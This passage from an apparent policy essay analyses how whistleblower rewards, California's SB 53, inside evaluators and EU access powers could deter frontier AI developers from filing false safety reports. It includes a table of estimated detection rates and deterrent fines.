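An employee with the right documents can supply the first three links of the chain: a reason to look behind the report, proof of a discrepancy, and evidence of intent. Some American laws reward people for this. The securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who sue a company for defrauding the government can keep a share of what the government recovers.

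Dyck and colleagues studied 216 corporate frauds. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and the False Claims Act, which pays awards to whistleblowers, often applies. They exposed only 14% in other industries. Health care made up a small part of the sample and may differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that awards matter.

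However, awards depend on the size of the fine. Suppose an employee who comes forward has an 80% chance of losing a job worth $1 million, and the employee's documents give the authority a 42% chance of successfully imposing a penalty (60% × 70%). If money were the only motive, the award would have to be at least $1.9 million ($800,000 ÷ 0.42). That would require a fine of $6.3 million if the employee receives 30% of it, or $19 million if the employee receives 10%. A 30% share of California's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, less than a year's salary for the engineer in the earlier example.

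Polinsky and Shavell warn that rewards open to everyone may also lead too many people to spend effort hunting for the same violators, as when too many boats fish the same waters. Employees who come across evidence at work don't have to hunt for it, so an award limited to insiders would avoid most of this waste. Such an award could still attract weak accusations from people with a grudge, which would raise q unless investigators insisted on documents.

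SB 53 protects whistleblowers but offers them no award. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who is covered and weakened the safeguards. The law's own protections apply to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed that a colleague had thrown away test runs might not qualify, and a contractor wouldn't. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, including false statements that breach SB 53.

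The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was introduced in the US Senate in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover warnings about serious dangers even if the company had broken no law. It would not offer awards to whistleblowers.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain an employee's position can be. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

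The researchers reject that account and say OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, although talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, but even a justified dismissal may make other employees more cautious with evaluators, especially if they don't know exactly which rule their colleagues broke. SB 53 gives these employees little reassurance because it protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to private evaluators.

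### Proposals for frontier developers

Anthropic has moved from supporting transparency laws to supporting compulsory tests, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported in June 2026. The framework Anthropic (2026) published that month would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that at least one qualified independent evaluator should publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further in November and called for evaluators inside the companies.

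Evaluators who work inside a developer strengthen the first two links of the chain because they can check every report against the logs. They may also hear conversations that reveal intent. But under the June proposal, developers would hire their own evaluators, as factories hired their own auditors under Gujarat's old system. The proposal does ask governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. A scheme closer to the Gujarat experiment would also have an authority assign the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat some of their work.

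The next table shows estimates of how much each change would help. The inside evaluators are as accurate as the auditors in the earlier example, but check every report. In the row on employees, insiders bring investigators documents on 20% of false reports and make wrong accusations about 2% of honest ones. Investigators believe 30% of the wrong accusations.

| Change | Links it strengthens | p | q | Smallest sanction that deters | Honest developer's expected loss |
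|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.0% | 1.0% | $7.5 billion | $75 million |
| Random audits of one report in five | First and second | 7.8% | 1.0% | $4.4 billion | $42 million |
| Independent evaluators inside the developer | First and second | 18.9% | 0.8% | $1.7 billion | $14 million |
| Inside evaluators who hide half of what they find | First and, less strongly, second | 9.5% | 0.4% | $3.3 billion | $14 million |
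| Employees with documents | First, second and third | 12.4% | 1.1% | $2.7 billion | $31 million |
| An authority that acts half as often again | Fourth | 7.5% | 1.5% | $5.0 billion | $75 million |

With independent evaluators, the European Union's maximum fine for a company this size, $1.5 billion, would be only about $160 million too small to deter the lie. If the evaluators hid half of what they found, it would be $1.8 billion too small. As before, acting more often on the same evidence does not reduce the burden on honest developers.

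Evaluators are cheap for a large developer. A resident team of 20 people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 0.02% of the invented developer's revenue. For a company with revenue of $500 million, it would be 2%. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Funding evaluators through a levy proportional to revenue would answer part of that objection. The risk that an evaluator leaks developers' secrets or has them stolen may matter more to developers than the expense.

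The Carnegie report focuses on making SB 53 work. It recommends stronger evaluation and that California ensure the government hears enough about serious incidents. Together these would strengthen the first two links. The report also says the state still has to decide how detailed developers' safety frameworks should be. More detail would help with the third link, since OpenAI could defend itself over GPT-5.3-Codex partly by pointing to ambiguous wording in its framework.

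Powers to demand access can strengthen the first four links, because the same public authority can open an investigation, obtain the evidence and decide to act. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the model and its source code. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, but SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections. Such powers raise p only if the authority has enough skilled staff to use them and developers expect that it will. They also depend on the developer having kept the version it tested.
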